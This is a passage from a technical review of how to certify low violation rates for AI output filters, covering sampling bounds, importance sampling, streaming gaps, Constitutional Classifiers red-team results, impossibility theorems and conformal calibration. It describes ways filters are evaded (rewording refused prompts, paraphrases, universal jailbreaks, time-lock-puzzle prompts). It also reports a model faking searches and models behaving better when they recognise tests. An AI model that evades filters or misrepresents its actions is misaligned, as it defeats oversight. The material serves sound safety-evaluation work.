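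Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers heat and shake components to make faults appear sooner. He sampled about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories three times each, as a conventional benchmark might, and then 100 times each. For all four models he tested, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower with 100 samples than with three. A developer who had relied on three samples would have passed prompts that sometimes fail.

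Two of the models had almost the same safety scores in the short test, 0.978 for Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B. With 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. These failures include incoherent answers and answers that avoid the request without explicitly refusing it. The rates for harmful outputs alone were 5.4% and 1.3%.

More sampling does not explain the whole contrast. The short test gave half a point for failing to refuse explicitly. On that scale, the 100-sample results come to about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Taking more samples of the same prompts at the same temperature makes an average more precise but shouldn't shift it. With about 270 responses per model in the short test, gaps this large are also unlikely to be due to chance. Something else probably differed between the two runs, such as the scoring. The finding about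 occasional failures doesn't depend on this comparison, since a prompt sampled 100 times has more chances to fail.

Broadwater also converts the rates into expected failures per 100,000 queries, about 19,500 for Gemma. That number would apply only to a service whose users send only prompts like his, which all come from risk categories.

### When real inputs differ from the test

Suppose a filter never fails on English prompts, and all 1,000 test prompts are in English. In real use, a fifth of prompts are in Swahili. The filter's classifier doesn't work in Swahili, so the filter accepts every Swahili draft. If 10% of those drafts break the policy, 2% of all released outputs are violations, nearly seven times the bound. If every Swahili draft broke the policy, the rate would be 20%, and if all users also wrote in Swahili, it would be 100%. The English test would find no violations in any of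 these cases, even with a million more prompts. Kaur makes the general point that a zero count under one distribution sets no upper limit on the rate under another unless some assumption links the two.

Her measurements suggest that developers can't assume such a link. She compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where higher means more alike, the average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 between prompts in the same benchmark, but only about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so zero violations on both is still not evidence about ordinary traffic.

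The real queries represent only ordinary use. Kaur points out that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intend. Checking that would take a large collection of real attacks, and she knows of no public one.

A test that uses only harmful requests also misses violations that harmless requests produce. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote plainly harmless requests set in risky domains and gave them to a video generator. Their automatic scorers found harm in 23.8% of the clips, compared with 2.7% for ordinary harmless requests.

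A developer can extend the bound from the test to use by assuming that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, and that each kind has the same violation rate in both. The violation rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test, so the bound for use is c times the bound for the test. With c = 2, the bound of 0.299% becomes 0.60%.

A developer who knows how common each kind of input is can reweight the test results. For ordinary scores, this means multiplying the observed violation rate in each group by the group's share of real traffic and adding up the results. With a zero count the answer is zero whatever the shares, so the weights have to go into the bound. In the Swahili example, the rate in use is

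0.8·p(English) + 0.2·p(Swahili)

and the bound is the highest value this can take among all pairs of rates that would give a clean test at least 5% of the time.

| English prompts | Swahili prompts | Bound on the rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 0.30% |
| 900 | 100 | 0.59% |
| 990 | 10 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 20.2% |

Reweighting therefore helps when the developer knows the shares and has tested every common group reasonably well. If the test included no Swahili prompts, there are no Swahili results to reweight, and the bound has to allow for every Swahili output being a violation. Reweighting also fails if the shares change after the test, or if the prompts within a group are unrepresentative. Swahili prompts translated from a textbook, for example, may be much easier for a classifier than the slang people type.

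The most direct approach is to take the test inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release.

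When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI also had a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, but it covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those categories, the simulation was right in 92% of cases, while the older prompts were right in 54%, close to chance. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

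One prediction for GPT-5.4 was much further off. The model sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the test software and the production system. They estimate that without those differences, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough for accurate predictions if the model's tools and surrounding software behave differently in the test than in production.

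Their method also doesn't cover new kinds of input. If a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, users will send requests that appear in no earlier conversation. Williams and colleagues warn that even reweighting a skewed sample will not reveal the failures those requests cause.

Most outside testers have no access to production logs. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat could still give outside testers a rough idea of which failures are common.

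Models are also less likely to recognise real conversations as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will undercount violations. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found a refusal rate 11.8 percentage points higher when the prompt presented the request as part of an evaluation, but this was a pilot with only 20 items, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

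### What reaches users without being counted

Even with realistic inputs, a test usually collects one finished output per prompt from one configuration of the system. Users may receive text that the filter never checked. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, its product for connecting applications to a filtering service checks only inputs by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a copy from October 2024, lists an "annotate only" setting for approved customers, which labels harmful content but does not block it. If the developer tests a copy of the system with full filtering and then deploys one of these configurations, the zero count comes from a different system than the one people use.

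The developer can find the gap by checking the logs for any route to the user (the app, the programming interface, exported files) that shows fewer classifier checks than released outputs. The developer can also set the filter to reject a harmless phrase and see whether the phrase reaches the user by any route. After closing a gap, the developer should repeat this check and review a fresh sample from that route, because its users may send different inputs.

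Many chatbots stream text to the user while the model is still writing it, and the filter may check it too late. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, in which the filter checks each piece of text before the user sees it, and an asynchronous mode, in which text is sent immediately and the user may see inappropriate content before the filter has checked it. The check during streaming can also be weaker than the one the developer tested. In a gateway that Cisco documents, the streaming check looks only for fixed patterns and does not use the language model that otherwise judges the text. After the first release of text, the gateway checks again each time at least 500 more characters have accumulated.

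If a test scores only the final record, an answer that the filter stopped halfway counts as a success even if the user has already read the harmful part. Cao and colleagues avoid this by counting the harmful frames a viewer sees before the filter acts. Without a filter, their video generator showed an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. Checking every section of video with a video language model cut this to 0.91. When they reduced computation by calling that model only when a quick score inside the generator triggered it, the average was 2.35. A developer can find the same problem in a text system by logging when each piece of text went out and when its check finished. The retest should score everything shown on the screen before the block and count the whole stream as one trial.

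Some harm comes from a combination of outputs that the policy permits individually. If an assistant has a daily payment limit, a filter that checks one payment at a time would pass ten payments that together exceed it. Similarly, a video of a figure stepping over a railing can look harmless in every frame. When Cao and colleagues replaced the video language model in the lower-compute version of their method with a detector that judges frames separately, the average number of harmful frames shown rose from 2.35 to 8.26.

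To find such harm, reviewers have to read everything one user received over a day or a week, including in separate conversations. Each trial is then one user's history rather than one output. If the 1,000 clean outputs came from 50 users, the bound on the share of users who receive something harmful is 5.8%.

The chance of seeing an ordinary violation also grows with use. At a violation rate of 0.299%, the highest that the clean test does not rule out, a user who receives 200 outputs in a year would have a 45% chance of seeing at least one violation, if violations occur independently.

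Real users may also reword a request after the filter refuses it, whereas a test usually records the refusal and moves on to the next prompt. The prompts that follow a refusal therefore form a distribution of their own. Cao and colleagues took 366 requests that their prompt filter had blocked and had the model that served as the filter rewrite them, with up to eight attempts for each. The model then accepted rewritten versions of 154 requests (42%). Without any further filter, the videos from these rewrites had fewer harmful frames than those from the original requests, but still an average of 14.93.

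OpenAI's deployment simulation generates only one response per conversation, so it doesn't cover users who persist after a refusal. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their predictions in early experiments, but they were predicting average rates over all traffic, and users who persist may be a small minority of that traffic. A developer can check whether persistence matters by comparing the violation rate in messages that follow a refusal with the rate elsewhere. If the rate is higher after refusals, the test should include conversations that continue past the refusal, with each conversation counted as one trial. Developers need a separate test for users who set out to defeat the filter.

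### Retesting after a change

A zero count applies to one version of the generator, the classifier and the policy. Classifier thresholds differ even among models from the same developer. Anthropic gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those for its other models, which provides greater assurance but blocks more harmless requests. A zero count for Fable 5 wouldn't apply to a model with a smaller margin, even if everything else were the same.

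Changing the instructions that accompany each request can matter as much as changing the model. *Lumen-bench* (2026) compared neutral instructions with instructions that stressed ethics, using 27 models that can operate software tools. The odds of a violation were about 11 times as high with the neutral instructions. The analysis left out three other models that had no violations at all, so the difference does not hold for every model.

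How much of an old test survives depends on what changed:

| Change | What the developer can keep | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| New generator or new instructions | The guarantee that every output lies in C, if the final check is the same | The violation count, on fresh outputs |
| Stricter threshold, filter refuses | The old bound, since the system releases fewer of the same drafts | The false-block rate |
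| Stricter threshold, filter redraws or alters | The stored drafts, as test material | The violation count, since the replacements are new outputs |
| Looser threshold or retrained classifier, filter refuses | The stored drafts, to run through the new version | The drafts that only the new version accepts |
| New policy, same system | The stored outputs | The labels, which reviewers assign again under the new rule |

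The developer can make these savings only if it has stored both the rejected drafts and the released outputs, along with the version of each component.

Violation rates can also change while the model stays the same. In the OpenAI data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that updates to the instructions may explain part of this variation. Changes in what users ask for may explain more of it. A developer can detect such shifts by reviewing a random sample of released outputs every week. If a week's sample of 300 outputs contains no violations, the upper bound on that week's violation rate is about 1%. Ten such weeks combined give a bound of about 0.1%, but only if neither the system nor its users changed over those weeks.

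## Searching for rare and deliberately caused failures

If a system breaks the policy once in a million outputs, a random sample of a million outputs has a 37% chance of containing no violations. Estimating the rate to within about 10% would take 100 million outputs. People could not read that many, and an automatic judge's false alarms would far outnumber the real violations. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make rare failures common during a test and then correct the estimated rate to account for this.

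### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. It then weights each output by how much less (or more) often the real model would have produced it. Let g(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, q(y) the probability under the proposal, and b(y) a marker that is 1 if y breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is

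p = Σ g(y)·b(y) = Σ q(y)·w(y)·b(y), where w(y) = g(y)/q(y)

The tester draws n outputs from the proposal, adds up the weights of the violating ones, and divides by n.

Suppose a model breaks the policy ten times in a million on some prompt. One of the ten answers is harmful from the start, and the other nine begin as refusals and then turn harmful. The table gives two possible proposals.

| Answer | Model | Narrow proposal | Weight | Broad proposal | Weight |
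|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful from the start | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.25 | 0.000004 |
| Refusal that turns harmful | 0.000009 | 0.0000045 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.000036 |
| Plain refusal | 0.99999 | 0.4999955 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the broad proposal, 1,000 draws contain about 250 harmful answers of each kind. Their weights add up to 0.01, so the estimate is 0.01/1,000, or ten in a million, which is correct. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Sampling the model directly would take about 44 million draws to be as precise.

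The narrow proposal makes only one kind of failure common. In more than 99% of tests, the 1,000 draws include no refusal that turns harmful, and the estimate is near one in a million, ten times too low. A tester can't detect the error from the data, because the 500 or so harmful answers all have the same small weight, which makes the result look precise. In the remaining tests, one such refusal turns up with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.2%, 200 times too high. The method is unbiased because the estimates average to the true rate over many tests, even though almost every individual estimate is wrong.

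Suppose we now add a filter that rejects every answer that is harmful from the start and accepts every refusal that turns harmful. The true rate of residual violations is nine in a million, but a test with the narrow proposal will nearly always yield zero violations. This is weaker evidence than a zero from ordinary sampling, because the violation rate is only guaranteed to be at most the largest weight times the rate under the proposal. With 1,000 clean draws, the upper bound is therefore 2 × 0.299%, or about 0.6%.

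Errors by the judge also have a larger effect. If the judge wrongly flags one plain refusal in 1,000 draws, that refusal has a weight of 2, so the estimate again rises to 0.2%.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the model, with its tendency to refuse partly removed, as the proposal. They measure the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and partly cancel it while the model writes. If the edit is too strong, the edited model writes text that the original would almost never produce, and the estimates become erratic. They therefore blend the two models' predictions at each step, or switch to the original model after the opening words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the test questions.

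Blending guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the model can, which the method requires, but it doesn't keep the weights small. With an even blend, the weight of a 100-token passage can in principle reach 2^100, or about 10^30.

The researchers tested five open-weight models on 313 undisguised harmful questions and used a fine-tuned language model to judge the answers. For most questions, 1,000 draws from the proposal gave about the same estimate of the probability of a harmful answer as 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 draws can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

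The comparison left out questions for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. It therefore confirms the method only down to about one in 10,000, and some published estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender is exactly 0.0, yet the same model has an estimated 14% chance of answering a close paraphrase harmfully. A language model sampled at temperature 1 gives every text some probability, so the zero is presumably either an estimation error or the result of rounding.

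### Searching the tree of outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible outputs form a tree, and the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search this tree for harmful outputs and add up their probabilities. Because the search finds only some of the harmful outputs, the sum is a lower bound on the true probability of harmful output. The bound needs no confidence level and holds however badly the search performs. When the beginning of an answer is harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful and stops searching that branch. It prioritises branches that are probable and on which the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers.

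In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of 5.2%, which corresponds to about 69 clean answers. With the same budget, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. The true probability is therefore probably between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

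Only the lower bound is strictly sound. The upper bound comes from the same Clopper–Pearson formula as the zero-count bound and has 95% confidence. A claim that violations are rare needs an upper bound, so the search can refute such a claim but cannot support it.

The bound is also exact only for whatever the judge counts as harmful. In three of the four published tests, the judge was a list of three terms. In the explosives test, an answer counted as harmful if it named one of three common chemicals, so an encyclopaedia entry that named one would have counted too.

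### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work at Anthropic on a different quantity, the risk from the worst of a large number of prompts. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled response did. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. In their data it roughly follows a power law:

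−log p_max(n) = A·n^(−k)

where n is the number of prompts, and A and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest test prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore expect harmful responses at that scale before having seen any.

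The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

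Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective prompt would elicit the keyword more than 50% of the time. All the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to what they see.

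### Using these methods on a filtered system

All three groups tested language models without a separate filter.

| | Angell and colleagues | Nazeri and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Estimated probability for a prompt | Lower bound for a prompt | Forecast for the worst of many prompts |
| Access needed | The model's weights | Token probabilities and internal activations | Token probabilities, or many samples per prompt |
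| Judge of harm | A language model | Mostly lists of terms | A fixed sentence or keywords |
| Tested with a filter | No | No | No |

Importance sampling would be easy to adapt to a filter that refuses. The tester counts a draft only if it breaks the policy and the filter accepts it, and the weights stay the same. If the filter redraws until it accepts an output, the tester also has to divide by the share of drafts the filter accepts for that prompt. If the filter alters drafts, many drafts can lead to the same released text, so the tester has to weight the drafts but judge the released text. In each case, the proposal distribution should make the filter's misses common, and a version of the model that only refuses less may not do that.

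The tree search needs a larger change because it would have to follow each branch to its end. An answer with a harmful opening remains harmful whatever follows, but the filter may still reject it because of a later sentence. Counting every continuation as a released violation could therefore overstate the true rate, and the bound would no longer be sound.

Jones and colleagues' repeated-sampling method needs no access to the model's internals, so a tester could apply it to the whole system from outside. But it needs about ten prompts whose probability of eliciting a failure is large enough to measure. A good filter may block every failure in hundreds of samples per prompt, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

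### When someone is trying to cause a failure

The average violation rate is a sensible measure for ordinary users, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Suppose only one prompt defeats a filter, it works every time, and users send it once in a billion requests. The average violation rate is then one in a billion, and no realistic random test would find the problem. But an attacker who finds the prompt succeeds every time and can publish it for others to use.

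Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 0.1% chance of producing at least one success, and 3 million have a 95% chance. If the attempts use different prompts with success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to succeed. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the extrapolation work, gives the example of a technique that fails thousands of times in a test and then works after a million attempts in real use.

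Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repeated sampling on their five models. They first generated one answer to each of the 313 questions by taking the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each question.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
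| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples per question, a few mistakes by the judge can change the results substantially. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of the questions, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that this judge does better. If every flag on Olmo's answers were a false alarm, and these were spread evenly over the questions, the false-alarm rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms alone would lead the judge to report a harmful answer for about 18% of the questions for Llama 3.1 8B too, well short of 74%. However, false alarms could be more frequent on Llama's answers, and people would have to read a sample of the flagged answers to find out.

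Repeating an identical prompt works only if something in the system varies between attempts. A classifier that screens prompts will normally give the same prompt the same score every time, so an attacker has to reword it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, with no attempt to deceive. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. To have an even chance of getting a harmful answer, an attacker would need about 745,000 attempts with the original wording but four with that paraphrase.

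### The Constitutional Classifiers red-team exercises

The best-documented attacks on a filtered system come from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both the prompts and the outputs of a Claude model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

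*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first exercise. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered bounties of up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions. It estimates that 183 of them took an active part. They spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

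The zero applies only to universal jailbreaks. At the half-detail standard, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest question, and four contained an answer to the hardest. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a jailbreak covering only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues targeted universal jailbreaks because they thought someone without expertise would need reliable and detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. That argument is reasonable for amateurs building weapons, but it doesn't apply to a policy under which a single forbidden answer is enough to cause harm.

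The grader was also fallible. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, because people had found weaknesses in the scoring rather than in the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until an investigation traced it to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 according to The Decoder (2025). VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that participants had to beat eight levels, all about chemical weapons, with one jailbreak. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, there were 339 active participants and more than 300,000 interactions. The system held for five days, but four people eventually got through all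 eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. Anthropic later confirmed that participants had found one in a post that calls the exercise a bug bounty.

The two results are compatible. If each participant is one trial, no successes among 183 gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate. One success among 339 is a rate of 0.3%, and a group of 183 people with that rate would find nothing 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed between the exercises, and the classifiers probably did too. Still, the first result could not rule out a universal jailbreak, and one was found within weeks.

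Average rates could not have settled this either. In an automated test of a later version, the classifiers stopped more than 95% of attacks, while the model without them stopped 14%. Some attacks still succeeded, but no single method of disguise got the model to answer all ten questions. The average depended on which attacks the researchers had generated, so it didn't show whether a determined person could find a better one.

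*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the 2026 successor, which went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions. Yet 1,700 hours is less than half the time spent on the first exercise, and the public demonstration that followed that exercise produced a break. Even if each hour were an independent trial, the result would rule out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. But the hours are not independent, because attackers learn as they go, and a new technique can make their earlier failures irrelevant.

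### Theorems about what filters cannot do

Red-teaming can show that a particular filter fails. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some settings no efficient filter can succeed.

Their main theorem concerns filters that screen prompts. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to open. Suppose an innocent-looking prompt contains a harmful request locked in such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't open it. They prove that for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones.

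If a filter can't tell two sources apart, it must accept prompts from both at nearly the same rate. A filter that blocks 2% of the innocent prompts would therefore miss about 98% of the harmful ones. It could catch them all only by blocking nearly everything, but the theorem requires it to accept most innocent prompts.

Ball and colleagues extend the result in several directions:

- If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that anyone can use, even a filter that takes longer than the model to run can fail, provided that its running time stays within polynomial limits.
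- For any model, there is another model of similar speed, and a definition of harm, such that every efficient output filter fails to distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs.
- A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail, if the model has a type of watermark that survives the rewriting.

All of these results depend on widely used but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The prompt theorem establishes that *some* model defeats every fast filter, but the researchers had to construct that model. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that cryptographers have seen artificial-looking weaknesses become real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely an ordinary language model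 is to behave like the constructed one.

The output theorem also requires a definition of harm that neither the model nor the filter can evaluate. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is more relevant to a business plan with hidden consequences than to an insult. It also applies only to filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newer system begins with a probe of the model's activations, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although this doesn't prove that the probe works.

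Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) look for a similar limit in practice in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible, and that a filter with a limited budget may miss some of those that remain. They tested several kinds of filter on a range of current models, increasing the number of queries each filter could make to the model. For every model and every filter, the measured rate of harmful outputs fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

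This plateau has other possible explanations. The researchers labelled outputs as harmful with a keyword rule. If that rule wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, the measured rate will level off near f even when the filter has removed all real harm. The filters were also mostly simple heuristics, such as choosing the candidate with the lowest keyword-based risk score. A filter that must always choose a candidate will release something harmful whenever all the candidates are harmful, but a fallback would prevent this. The experiment is good evidence about these filters under this measure, but much weaker evidence of a limit that all filters share.

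A probability above zero may also be too small to matter. For Phi-4 at a low temperature, Nazeri and colleagues calculated one lower bound of about 4 in 10^34. The true probability may be much higher, but proving that it isn't zero doesn't show that a violation is likely in any realistic period of use.

These arguments don't establish the failure rate of any particular filter or show that filters have no value. Sharma and colleagues measured the benefit of their filters by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from the first red-team exercise. With safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Screening the prompts reduced this to 2%, and screening the outputs as well reduced it to 0.5%. That system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version refused far less ordinary traffic and stopped even more of the replayed attacks, but the red-teamers had written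 those attacks against the earlier version.

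## Calibrating the classifier: what can be certified and how many harmless outputs are lost

A filter that replaces every output with the same refusal has no residual violations, but nobody would use it. A claim about violations therefore means little without the false-block rate.

Some calibration procedures also return this filter when they have too little data to return any other. Ray often found this when calibrating filters for AI agents, and reports such results separately as vacuous.

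### The trade-off curve

For each miss rate, there is a lowest false-block rate that any rule based on the classifier's scores can reach. Together these pairs form the classifier's trade-off curve, which engineers usually plot as a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. In one of Ray's simulations, the scores of compliant outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of violations follow the same curve shifted up by 2.5. The curve then passes through these points:

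| Miss rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest false-block rate | 4.9% | 11.2% | 19.6% | 43.1% | 72.2% | 88.9% |

A miss rate of exactly zero would require blocking everything, because a violation can have any score, however low. This is still a good classifier, since it scores a random violation higher than a random compliant output 96% of the time. For 23 real judges that Ray tested on instructions to AI agents, the figure was between 66% and 86%.

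To see why no rule can do better than the curve, suppose a classifier gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant outputs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

The best rule starts by blocking outputs with the score that has the most violations per compliant output. Blocking high and medium scores misses 5% of violations and blocks 20% of compliant outputs. Allowing some medium-scoring outputs and blocking low-scoring ones instead, to catch the same number of violations, would block 16 times as many compliant outputs for each violation caught.

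Ray applies this argument, which goes back to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, to any filter that makes a single decision from fixed information. Rescaling the score or applying further rules to it doesn't help, because the filter still can't distinguish between outputs with the same score.

New information can lower the curve, but only if the classifier uses it. Ray took 123 tool calls by an AI agent and presented each to a judge twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from an untrusted document. The call was identical in both versions, so a judge given only the call could do no better than chance. Given the context as well, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 96.7% of pairs (counting ties as half), a 3-billion-parameter model in 56.1%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model in 50%.

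### Policies that a program can check exactly

The trade-off disappears if a program can evaluate the policy without error. Ray proves that a filter can then enforce the policy with no misses and no false blocks if every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterwards, and if the program can recognise that step before the action takes effect.

A daily payment limit meets both conditions. A rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed does not, even though a program can easily recognise payments and confirmations. The filter may allow a payment that is never confirmed, or block one that the user would have confirmed.

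The guarantee also depends on the facts the program receives. A daily limit, for example, needs a trustworthy clock. The rule must be able to block something, since a rule that no action can break also produces zero violations. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. For simpler rules, such as spending limits and bans on sending anything after the user revokes access, a program can always tell.

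### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Most classifiers make errors, so the developer has to choose a point on the trade-off curve. Conformal calibration chooses it from a sample of known violations:

1. Fix the classifier, then collect n outputs that people have judged to break the policy and that played no part in its training.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
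3. Multiply the target miss rate by n + 1 and round down to get k.
4. Set τ to the k-th lowest score, and block every output that scores τ or more.

With 99 violations and a target of 5%, k is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.08, 0.13, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.31, then τ is 0.31, and four of the 99 violations would pass.

Suppose a new violation comes from the same source. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The filter accepts the violation only if its score is one of the lowest five, which has a 5% chance. Ties can only reduce this chance, because the filter blocks a score equal to τ. The argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is.

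The procedure doesn't use compliant outputs, so it doesn't limit the false-block rate. The developer has to measure that rate separately, on compliant outputs.

If k rounds down to zero, there is no score to use as a threshold, and the procedure returns the filter that blocks everything. Avoiding this requires at least 19 violations for a 5% target, 99 for a 1% target, and 999 for a 0.1% target.

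Certifying a very low violation rate through calibration can take as many labelled outputs as testing the released outputs directly. If 1% of drafts break the policy and the filter refuses what it rejects, a miss rate of 0.01% leaves one violation per million requests. Calibrating to that miss rate takes at least 9,999 violations, and finding that many among ordinary drafts means labelling about a million drafts. For 95% confidence in the particular threshold, the developer needs about 30,000 violations, and so about 3 million labelled drafts. A test of released outputs that found no violations would need the same number to support the same rate. With the classifier in the table of bell curves, the resulting filter would also block about 89% of compliant outputs.

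### What the 5% is an average over

The argument requires the new violation and the calibration violations to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Violations written by hired testers or collected from an older model may not be exchangeable with those the system will produce.

The labels must also be correct. Reviewers tend to overlook subtle violations, which the classifier also often scores low. Suppose they wrongly label the five lowest-scoring violations in the example as compliant. The developer then has 94 violations, k is 4, and τ becomes the ninth-lowest of the original 99 scores. The real miss rate is then 9% on average, although the calculation still gives 5%.

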